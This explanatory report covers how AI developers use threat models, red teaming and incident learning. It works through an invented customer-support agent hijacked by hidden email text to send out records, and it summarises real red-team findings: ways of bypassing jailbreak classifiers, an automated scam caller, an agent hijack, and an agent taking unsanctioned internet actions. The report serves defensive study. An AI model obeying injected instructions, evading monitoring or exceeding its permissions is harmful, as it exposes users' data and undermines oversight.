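# Threat modelling, red teaming and incident learning: how AI developers find and rank risks before and after release

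## The five sources of evidence about AI risk

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, cannot list in advance all the ways their products will be used. The same model may draft a tenancy letter, advise someone who is ill, write code for a payment system or help a fraudster. Before and after each release, developers must therefore decide which possible harms to work on first, since none has the staff to work on all of them, and whether to make the model available, to whom and with what protections. They draw on five sources of evidence for both decisions: threat models (written accounts of how a harm could come about), red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), feedback and usage data from customers, incidents, and research by outsiders.

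### Risk, safeguards and incidents

Risk combines the severity of a harm, meaning how bad it would be if it happened, with its likelihood, meaning how often one expects it in a stated period or number of uses. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, defines risk with the same two parts, as do the safety standards of most older industries. Microsoft's guide to threat modelling, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, points out that the number of uses matters for AI because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with users all over the world.

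Some industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (cited in Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). AI developers have no comparable figures, and when they call a risk "low", they are usually reporting someone's judgement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, developers' estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that exist often come from consulting experts because there is no long record of past failures to count.

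A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. It can be in the model (training it to refuse certain requests), around the model (a filter that blocks dangerous answers) or in the organisation (a rule that two people must approve a release). Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place. Suppose a chatbot has two million health conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000. That makes 200 dangerous answers a day. A filter that catches nine in ten leaves 20, and the developer has to decide whether 20 is acceptable. The nine-in-ten figure is the least certain part of this estimate. Many AI safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record in real use, as Ziosi and colleagues note, so such figures come largely from tests and may fall once people try to get round the filter.

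An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, it is an incident if an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) deletes a company's customer database, but a near miss if the database turns out to be a spare copy. Official definitions vary, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, count only actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, covers some events in which nobody gets hurt, such as a model using deception outside a test to get round its developer's monitoring, provided this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.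 A developer's statement that it had no incidents last year is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it used.

Near misses are worth recording because they provide much of the same information as incidents, with far less harm. International aviation rules require investigators to look into them without assigning blame, and bank regulators treat them as an input to risk management, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI.

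Staged release means giving a model to a small, monitored group before widening access. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws in software. It first let partners in its Project Glasswing programme use the model for defensive work, then added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Staged release limits how many people can misuse a model, and it gives the developer evidence from real use while it can still easily change course.

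### The two meanings of "threat modelling"

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the word "threat" comes from computer security, where it means an event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. AI developers borrowed the term and now use it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Threat modelling in the security sense covers threats to the AI system. The analyst lists what needs protecting, such as customers' data or the integrity of the instructions the system follows, finds every place where outside material enters, and works out what an attacker could do there. This is harder for language models because they may treat incoming text as an instruction, whereas conventional programs usually treat it as data. For example, an assistant that reads a customer's email may open a message containing a hidden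 instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection.

In AI safety, threat modelling covers threats the AI system poses to the world. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as working out how various actors might use an advanced model to cause harm, and mapping the paths to that harm. The common threat models among major developers concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

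Ziosi and colleagues call the two uses "very different". An email assistant can pass a thorough security review without anyone asking whether the underlying model could help a novice grow a pathogen. The reverse can happen too. The two uses also require different expertise, since a software engineer can trace where untrusted text enters a product but would need a biologist to identify the hardest step in making a weapon.

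Still, the boundary is blurry. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has attacked the system and can then use it to harm others with its safeguards removed. Microsoft also includes accidents in its threat modelling, such as users trusting a confident wrong answer, and these involve no attacker. It seems better to keep one term and define a threat model broadly, as a written account of who or what could cause a harm through an AI system, by which steps, and with what result. Anyone who reports threat modelling should then state which kinds of harm it covered.

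### What each source contributes

The five sources become available at different points in a model's life, and each is strongest on a different kind of harm.

| Source | Earliest point at which a developer can have it | Kind of harm it is best at revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Before the model exists | Severe harms that have never happened |
| Red teaming | When a working version exists, before release | Failures that a hostile user can provoke |
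| Customer feedback and usage data | When the first real users arrive | Common harms in ordinary use |
| Incidents | At the first real failure, in testing or in use | Harms that arise when several things go wrong together |
| Outside research | At any time for AI in general; for the developer's own model, once outsiders have access | Harms the developer is badly placed to notice |

**Threat models** produce risk scenarios, which are specific paths from a cause to a harm, with steps that someone can test or estimate. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might help bring it about, or start from something the model can do and ask where it might lead. The other sources provide little evidence about disasters without precedent. However, a threat model contains only what someone thought of. According to the security blog Shostack + Friends, a team without a structured method may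 rank highest the threats that came to mind first, and stop looking once it has found a few that seem serious.

**Red teaming** shows which prompts or sequences of actions broke a system and what the system then did. It tends to find many failures. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, as Ziosi and colleagues report. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, because red teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs. Results also depend on who the testers are, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and whether the model could use tools. A team that works only in English, for example, will miss failures in languages with little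 training text, where models tend to be less safe.

**Customer feedback and usage data** include complaints, bug reports and statistics on what people do with a product. They show how often something happens in real use, which is very hard to learn in a laboratory, and they reveal uses that nobody planned for. But feedback covers only what users notice and bother to report. Users don't complain about a wrong answer that looks right, and people who misuse a product don't complain when they get what they wanted. Automated monitoring catches some of what users don't report. In a study of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. That share may not carry over to misuse, because the person best placed to report it has good reason to keep quiet.

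**Incidents** show a developer the full chain of events, including which safeguards failed and in what order. Some harms become visible only this way. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, his conversations with ChatGPT showed that the model had given harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, over months and across many separate chats. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers test many behaviour controls on short interactions, where a harm that builds up slowly would not appear. However, somebody has usually suffered before this evidence exists, and past incidents are a poor guide to kinds of harm that have not occurred yet.

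**Outside research** covers work by academics, independent testing organisations and security researchers, along with public records of failures at other companies. It matters partly because companies publish so little about their own failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents it examined. But outsiders choose their own subjects, and may never study the product or harm that a given developer most needs to know about. They often have limited access to the model, which makes them more likely to miss problems. Public incident databases may also over-represent the events that attracted the most attention.

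### Gaps that the sources share

Using all five sources helps most when they have different gaps, but their gaps often overlap. If a red team tests only the scenarios in the threat model, it will miss the same risks that the analysts failed to imagine. Feedback and usage data also share a gap, because both come from the product's users, and the people an AI system harms are often not its users.

Allmendinger and colleagues give an example of a harm that nearly every source of evidence can miss. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their revenue. People searching would hardly have noticed which sites were missing, and a red team testing for dangerous outputs would have had no reason to check for this. The affected outlets noticed, and the event was recorded in a public database.

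The same researchers measured how well companies' written lists of risks match what later goes wrong. They took 1,901 incidents for which the company involved had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the event, and checked whether those reports mentioned that type of risk. In half of the cases they never did. The reports mentioned the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the flow of reliable information. Even when the disclosure of any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of incidents had none.

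Companies write these filings for investors, so an omission does not prove that the company's safety staff overlooked the risk. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a list of risks tends to reflect its purpose. This applies to safety threat models too. Developers' published policies on severe risks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour, so a team that takes its whole agenda from such a policy will have little to say about most of the harms in the incident databases.

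### How the evidence circulates

The sources work as a cycle. Threat models break each scenario into steps, and testers check whether the AI model can carry out those steps or help with them. Developers revise the threat models when testing or real use reveals a path nobody had considered or shows that a supposedly easy step is hard, and the next round of testing starts from the new version. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes part of this cycle. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the company found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, it added new ways of detecting this and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. After release, its staff also study summaries of many interactions from the same account, because some abuse looks harmless one request at a time.

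The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a similar cycle. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to identifying risks using sources that include monitoring after release, serious incidents and near misses. They also commit to writing scenarios for each severe risk and carrying out a full assessment before release. Serious incidents or near misses can oblige them to reassess their whole approach, even if the events involved another company's model, provided that model is similar to their own.

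The Code leaves open how to combine the evidence. A red team reports attacks that worked, a support desk reports complaints, and an expert guesses about an event that has never occurred. These kinds of evidence have no common unit, and Ziosi and colleagues list combining them into one usable picture of risk among the field's open questions.

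## Building a threat model

Evidence from different sources becomes easier to combine when it bears on the same step of the same risk scenario, and much of threat modelling consists of writing those steps down. According to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a well-formed scenario names the event that sets things off, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between in causal order, the points where a barrier could succeed or fail, and the final harm. An analyst can produce such scenarios by doing six things in order:

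1. Describe the system and how people really use it.
2. List what could be harmed.
3. List who or what could cause harm: an attacker, a careless user, the model itself.
4. Write the steps from each cause to the harm.
5. Note the safeguards that already exist at each step.
6. State what evidence would confirm or refute each step.

Analysts who begin with attackers tend to list only the things attackers want, and so leave out most accidents.

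In an invented example, an online appliance shop uses an AI agent to answer customer email. The agent reads incoming messages, looks up accounts and issues refunds.

### Describing the system and what it could harm

Microsoft advises teams to describe the system as it operates, because design documents leave out details. Its February 2026 guidance lists what to find out: which outside material the system takes in, how the software assembles the text the model sees, which tools the model can use, where a person must approve an action, and what enforces that requirement. In the invented shop, the design document says only that the agent "looks up" accounts. But the engineers reused an old staff login, so the agent can also edit and delete accounts. Staff have begun to give it long jobs over the weekend, which nobody planned for. A threat model based on the design document would miss both facts.

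Building a threat model takes several kinds of knowledge. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends inviting the engineers who build and test the system, security analysts, product owners who can weigh security against business goals, and people who are good at breaking software. The shop should add someone from the support desk, who knows what customers write, and someone who knows which of its products can injure people.

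Microsoft's February guidance gives three reasons why the usual method needs changing for AI. One is that the same input can produce different outputs, so analysts have to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures. A good answer from the shop's agent doesn't show that it will answer well every time.

Developers optimise models to be helpful, which also biases them towards following instructions and makes prompt injection easier. Agents have tools and memory, which let a failure spread. If the shop's agent saves a false note to a customer's account, it may act on that note weeks later.

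According to Microsoft, many teams find that AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at the systems' obvious boundaries. The company therefore treats the code that assembles the model's input as a security boundary. In the shop, this code combines the customer's email, account notes and the shop's instructions. If it doesn't label each part, the model has to infer which is which.

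The list of what could be harmed should include more than databases and passwords. Microsoft's list covers users' safety, their trust in the system, private data, and the integrity of the instructions the system receives and the actions it takes. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract things such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. To make the list, the team also has to decide what the system must never do. The shop might decide that the agent must never show one customer's records to anyone else, even when an exception would be convenient. Microsoft recommends rethinking any feature that a team cannot defend without unacceptable harm to people.

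### Finding the causes of harm

Most teams begin by brainstorming. Microsoft used to teach its engineers to find threats this way, and found that it "works a lot better with some structure". The structure it adopted is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat:

- spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else)
- tampering (changing data without authorisation)
- repudiation (denying an action one took)
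- information disclosure (exposing data to people with no right to see it)
- denial of service (overwhelming a system)
- elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have)

In Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, engineers draw a diagram of the system's parts and the data that moves between them, then look for threats at each part. For the shop, they would ask whether someone could write to it posing as another customer, or whether the sender of an email could use the agent's wider permissions.

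The main public catalogue of attacks specific to AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with countermeasures and case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project begun in 2024 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and expanded coverage of agents and language models. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, and users can filter it to separate emerging techniques from mature ones. Analysts can use it to check a finished list of attacks for omissions.

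Both tools are about security, so they help little with accidents. STRIDE has no category that naturally fits an honest customer who follows bad advice. Microsoft's February guidance names three patterns of accidental misuse to look for: people overestimate the system's abilities, use its answers outside the setting it was designed for, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot.

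The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, developed a broader scheme with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The scheme describes each scenario along three dimensions, and a scenario is concrete only when all three are specified. The deployment environment is where the model runs and under what constraints, including who uses it, what it connects to and who oversees it. The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

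*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this scheme to cyberattacks. The environments range from anonymous criminal servers to state operations run from machines cut off from the internet, and the attackers range from criminals who want to attack many targets at low cost to state-sponsored groups. One set of tests covers a single combination, in which a partly skilled attacker exploits known weaknesses using a model with standard hacking tools and unrestricted internet access. The results are much weaker evidence about a state group with its own store of flaws that are not publicly known than about the attacker tested.

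Analysts who concentrate on capability can easily neglect the deployment environment. Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' policies on severe risks do this. The same model can pose different risks in different environments. The shop's agent, for example, could not delete accounts if its login only let it read them. Touzet and colleagues similarly treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model. An analyst cannot tell from a high score on a hacking test who would use the skill or against whom.

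The source of a threat is not always a person with bad intentions. On the project page for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the Shanghai laboratory AI45Lab pairs each of four types of risk with a source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control from a model's tendency to undermine control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, and risks to society from a mismatch between the technology and existing institutions.

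*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a model that can help design dangerous DNA is less of a threat where companies that make DNA to order must check their orders. The framework is written for developers who publish their models' weights, and it distinguishes four tiers of actor, from ordinary users, who only run published tools, up to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. The tiers can combine, as when a professional team strips out a model's safeguards and republishes it for ordinary users to download. An analyst who assessed each tier separately would wrongly conclude that ordinary users could not get past the safeguards.

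Lists like these are only a starting point for harms without precedent. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers add to these lists through forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. The resulting scenarios should specify which tasks an attacker must complete, which model capabilities would help, and which other tools the attacker would need.

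### Four scenarios for the support agent

Each scenario below is invented, like the shop.

**Scenario A: the agent states wrong refund terms.** The shop shortens its return period, but the agent still works from an old copy of the policy. It gives a customer the old deadline, so the customer posts the item back too late and loses the money. Nobody involved is malicious. The only safeguard is a link to the current policy at the foot of each email. The shop could test for outdated answers by changing the policy in a test copy of the system and asking about refunds in many phrasings and languages. If the agent gave the new terms every time, the shop would have good reason to think an outdated answer unlikely. Testing whether customers trust the answer without following the link is harder, and complaints that quote the agent would be better evidence of that than laboratory tests.

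**Scenario B: hidden text makes the agent send customer records to an outsider.** A thief sends what looks like an ordinary complaint. It includes instructions in white text on a white background, which a human reader would not see. They tell the agent to collect other customers' details and email them to an address the thief controls. The table lists the steps.

| Step | Existing safeguard | Evidence that would confirm or refute the step |
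|---|---|---|
| The hidden text reaches the model | None | Send such an email to a test copy of the system and inspect what the model receives |
| The agent treats the text as an instruction | The shop has told the agent to ignore commands in emails | Repeat the attempt many times with varied wording |
| The agent opens other customers' accounts | None, since its login covers every account | Read the login's permissions and try a lookup |
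| The agent emails the records to the thief | None | Check whether the mail software restricts recipients, using made-up records |

Only the second step, where the agent treats the text as an instruction, needs repeated trials, because it depends on how the model behaves. An engineer can check most of the other steps in an afternoon by looking at settings and permissions. If the mail software blocked unknown recipients, the scenario as written would fail whatever the model did.

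**Scenario C: the agent gives unsafe advice about a product.** A customer asks whether a fan heater will work from an extension lead. The heater's manual forbids it, but the agent cannot see the manual and gives an answer that would suit most small appliances. The customer follows the advice, and the lead overheats and starts a fire, which may injure neighbours who never dealt with the shop. The safeguards are the printed manual in the box and an instruction that the agent should pass safety questions to staff. The instruction may fail because the customer asked whether the heater would work and never mentioned safety. The shop could test this by asking the agent everyday questions about each product and having a product engineer check the answers against the manuals. It should also count how often the agent passed the question to staff.

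**Scenario D: the agent deletes records during a long task.** Staff ask the agent to spend a weekend merging duplicate accounts without touching any that have an open order. The job produces more text than the model can handle at once, so the software condenses the earlier part into a summary, which leaves out the restriction. The agent then deletes accounts with open orders. The shop keeps only one backup, which the system overwrites every night, so by Monday the backup contains the damaged data too. The shop can check the permissions on the agent's login to confirm that it can delete accounts. To find out whether the agent loses track of the restriction, the shop would have to run a job of realistic length on a copy of the database, since a short test would never trigger the summary. The shop should also practise restoring accounts from the backup.

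### Fault trees and event trees

A scenario written as a single chain shows one route to a harm, but there are often several. Safety engineers in older industries map these routes with two kinds of diagram, and Touzet and colleagues show how to apply both to AI.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward to its causes. Analysts join the causes with AND where the harm needs all of them, and with OR where any one is enough. Here is a tiny fault tree for the theft of customer records in Scenario B:

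- Customer records reach an outsider. This needs **all** of the following:
  - The attacker gets an instruction to the agent, through **any** of these:
    - the text of an email
    - an attached document
    - a note saved earlier in an account
  - The agent obeys the instruction.
  - The system lets the agent send the records to the attacker.

Analysts then look for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the harm. This tree has three, one for each way in. A filter that strips hidden text from emails would remove one. A rule that limits where the agent can send records would do the most good, because every route passes through that step and the rule would remove all three.

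Every route also depends on the agent's obedience, so the shop could instead train or instruct the model to ignore such commands. That would help, but the model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next, whereas ordinary software can apply a rule about recipients the same way every time. Microsoft recommends controls of this sort, which assume that the model may misunderstand and limit the resulting damage. The rule should allow account details to go only to the address on file for that account, because if the agent could send records to whoever wrote the email, the thief would receive them.

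An event tree starts from a cause and works forward, with a yes-or-no question at each point where a safeguard might act. For the deletion in Scenario D, it could begin when the agent sends a command to delete live accounts:

- Does the database refuse the command?
  - **Yes:** nothing is lost, and the shop has a near miss to investigate.
  - **No:** does anyone notice before the system overwrites the backup?
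    - **Yes:** staff restore the accounts and lose some work.
    - **No:** the shop loses the records for good.

This tree shows that once the database accepts the command, recovery depends on someone noticing in time, and the agent does this work at weekends, when nobody is watching. Removing the agent's permission to delete would therefore help most. The shop could also keep older backups, which would give staff longer to notice and would help with human mistakes too.

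Engineers often combine the two methods, using an event tree to follow what happens after a cause and a fault tree to work out how each safeguard in that event tree might fail. A bow-tie diagram shows both on one page, with causes to the left of a central event, consequences to the right, and barriers on each side.

Analysts can also find bottlenecks from real events. In early 2026 MITRE investigated security incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on people's computers without constant human oversight. The team matched each incident to techniques in ATLAS and drew the sequence of the attacks. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that this let them identify "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. MITRE (2026) also identified countermeasures for the threats it mapped. The method can only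 find chokepoints in reported attacks.

In threat models about weapons, the bottleneck is often a skill. Tse and colleagues use the term "bottleneck capabilities" for the capabilities that most directly determine whether someone can cause a given harm. These capabilities deserve the most testing, because a model that helps only with the easy steps adds little to the danger. This is one reason to test whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. The Shanghai laboratory includes such a test because such help could significantly lower the technical barriers to making a biological weapon.

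A bottleneck may not last against an attacker. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers can use what they learn from the first 100 failed attempts in the next one. If the shop restricts the agent's email and later lets it open web links, a thief could try to get the agent to put customer details in a link's address. The tree would then need a new branch, because the email rule would no longer cover every route.

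Trees also work less well for harms that occur without any single part failing. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was designed for these cases. Analysts describe the system as a set of controllers, such as a filter, a manager or a monitoring team, and ask which of their decisions would be unsafe, and when. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous biology procedure while the human who could overrule it is slow to respond, so harm can follow without either breaking down. A team that draws only trees may miss combinations like this, particularly if AI systems fail mostly because of how their components interact.

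### How the work goes wrong

Sometimes a developer chooses its risk categories first and writes threat models afterwards to fit them. The criteria for choosing categories can cause this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's five criteria for the risk areas it will track. The harm must be plausible, severe, measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring a harm to be measurable is reasonable if a test result is supposed to trigger a safeguard, but it can exclude a harm because nobody has built a test for it yet. The same evaluation found that the developer described no process for identifying new kinds of risk before releasing a model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* offers a partial remedy by separately listing possible catastrophic outcomes that need more threat modelling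 before the company can measure them.

To check whether a developer wrongly built its threat models to fit preset categories, a reviewer can ask which scenario led it to add or change a category. If the developer has no example, and every threat model fits neatly under a category that predates it, the categories probably came first. The threat models may still be correct, but the developer is unlikely to learn anything unexpected from them.

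A threat model also goes out of date if nobody revises it after release. The clearest sign is that the system has changed since the last update, as when the shop last updated its threat model before the agent could issue refunds. Another sign is an incident that matches no written scenario and leads to no new one. Microsoft recommends frequent reviews, but a list of changes that trigger a review is easier to enforce. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest an AI model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release, and the same changes could trigger a threat model review. For an agent like the shop's, new permissions and new uses by staff should also trigger one.

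The Shanghai laboratory published its first results in July 2025 and version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) the following February. The new version adds more complex cyberattack scenarios and looks at how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools.

Some teams consider only malicious users. The security sense of "threat modelling" encourages this, and Touzet and colleagues still use the term mainly for harms that an adversary intends. A team that used that definition for the invented shop would find the theft of records but miss the wrong refund terms, the dangerous advice and the deleted accounts. A reviewer can check for this quickly by reading only the causes in each scenario. If every cause is a criminal, a hacker or a hostile state, someone should ask what happens when honest people use the system carelessly and when the model makes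 a mistake by itself.

Finally, a scenario may be too vague to test. "AI could help criminals steal customer data" is true, but a tester couldn't plan a test from it. Scenario B is detailed enough because it specifies the way in, the permissions and the way out. A developer can check a scenario by asking two testers to plan a test for it separately. If their plans have little in common, the scenario needs more detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a recognised need for more detailed threat models in AI risk assessment.

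Without a detailed threat model, even careful measurements can be hard to interpret. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory tested 18 models on their knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry and their ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. It could not rule out that most of them had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks, and it concluded that it would need detailed threat modelling and further assessment to say more.

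## Planning and running a red-team exercise

A detailed scenario, such as the theft of customer records in Scenario B, gives a red team a specific goal. The testers still have to decide how much of the system to attack, who should attack it, how long to keep trying and what to do with the failures they find.

### Choosing what to test

Microsoft has had a team for attacking its own AI systems since 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe what the team learned from more than 80 operations in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They advise starting with the harm, such as the theft of customer records, and working backward to the ways someone could cause it. A team that starts with its favourite attacks is more likely to produce findings that matter little outside the laboratory.

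Testers can rule out some attacks by considering what the system can do. A small model that can't read a coded message won't obey instructions hidden in one, so testing it with elaborate codes wastes time. Greater ability can also make a model more vulnerable. The larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family followed instructions better, which may make them easier to jailbreak (get past their safeguards with a specially written request). Testers can also narrow the list by considering where the system will be used, as they would in a threat model.

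The team describes every attack in the same five parts:

- the system, meaning the model or application under test
- the actor, meaning the person whom the testers imitate
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the stages of the attack, the method at each stage and the exact steps for repeating it
- the weakness that let the attack work
- the impact on people or on the system

The actor may be hostile or innocent. Microsoft's testers have posed as scammers, bereaved users and users who talk of harming themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user receives it than when a hostile one does. The scheme therefore covers the shop's Scenario C, in which a customer follows bad advice about a heater, as well as the theft of records.

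Before testing starts, the team also has to agree on what counts as a failure. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, give this advice for hacking requests, where most people who ask for help are defenders. They count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Similarly, an agent that passed every customer's question to staff would do very well on tests of Scenario C but be useless to the shop.

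### The model or the whole product

Testing a model on its own is simpler than testing a whole product, and the findings may apply to every product built on that model. But customers and attackers interact with the product, which also includes filters, databases, permissions and ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who look only at the model miss weaknesses elsewhere.

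One of their case studies concerns an application that used generative AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated version of a common video tool, and an attacker could potentially reach internal systems and gain extra permissions by uploading a specially made file. No test of the model would have found this weakness, because it was in the video tool. The product's engineers updated the tool and isolated it from the network.

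In another case study, the testers examined whether a powerful language model could carry out scams. They got the model to accept this aim, gave it information about persuasion, and connected it to speech software so that it could talk to a victim. The result was a working demonstration of an automated scam caller. The weakness was in the model's safety training, but the full danger became visible only when the testers connected the model to other tools. The testers showed that such a system is feasible but did not measure how many people would fall for it.

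Weaknesses in the model and in the software around it can also combine. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). CAISI found two conventional software flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

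A developer with time for only one kind of test should probably test the whole product, set up as customers will use it. If there is time, testing the bare model as well helps the developer judge how much the product's safety depends on the safeguards around the model.

### How much access testers get

Testers with the same access as the public can show what any member of the public could do. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT by trying to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four refused some requests and suspended accounts, but that the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours.

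Testers with more access can find more in the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave unusually deep access to CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes received early versions of its classifiers, AI filters that detect jailbreak attempts. They could test models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, which let them develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger safeguards. They also had design documents, lists of known weaknesses, the detailed content rules, and the classifiers' score for each attempt.

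The institutes found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after it.

| What the government testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Attackers could bypass detection by adding false statements about the text's status | Patched the weakness |
| A reusable jailbreak disguised harmful conversations from the detection system | Restructured the safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack |
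| Codes and altered characters hid harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content, whatever the code |
| Harmful text could pass in harmless-looking fragments | Adjusted the filters to cover the blind spots |
| An automated system could turn a weak jailbreak into an effective reusable one | Began using the result to improve its safeguards |

The restructuring probably did the most good, since a patch for one attack may leave similar attacks working.

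OpenAI gave UK AISI comparable access for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute could read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI switched off account bans so that testers could keep testing. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers.

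Deep access also makes the results harder to apply to real attackers. OpenAI points out that some of UK AISI's findings would have been much harder to make without it. A red-team report should therefore state what the testers could see and which protections were off. If the system under test is an agent, the testers should also limit what it may access. In one UK AISI exercise, described by OpenAI, a model took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet. The institute thinks one possible cause was that nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet.

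### Choosing the testers

In-house staff know how the product works and can start early, while it is still changing, but they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built it. Microsoft's red team looks for problems and leaves the product teams to fix them.

Developers need outside experts when nobody on the staff can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. Microsoft's team uses AI models for simple judgements, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes work with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and with specialists in elections and extremism.

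Regional experts can help cover languages and perspectives that a red team lacks. In 2024 most of Anthropic's red teaming was in English and from an American perspective, so it joined a project in Singapore that also covered Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. Microsoft found that the English safety training of its Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but this may not hold for languages with much less training text. In July 2026 Microsoft set up an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents the alliance as a way to identify new risks.

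Government institutes offer national security knowledge that few companies have, and some independence. But their arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, and the companies decided what to share.

Opening an exercise to the public brings in more testers, and more varied ones. One of the larger exercises reported in 2026 was a contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in outside material, as the thief does in Scenario B. UK AISI and the companies behind the models sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people took part in its two main waves, which lasted two weeks. They held 271,588 chats with 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers hid the models' names so people could not choose targets by reputation. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn,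 2026) reports that Gray Swan, which hosted the contest, relaunched its platform in October with $300,000 in prizes. Contests are less suitable for testing weapons knowledge, because even a successful test produces dangerous text that the organisers then have to contain.

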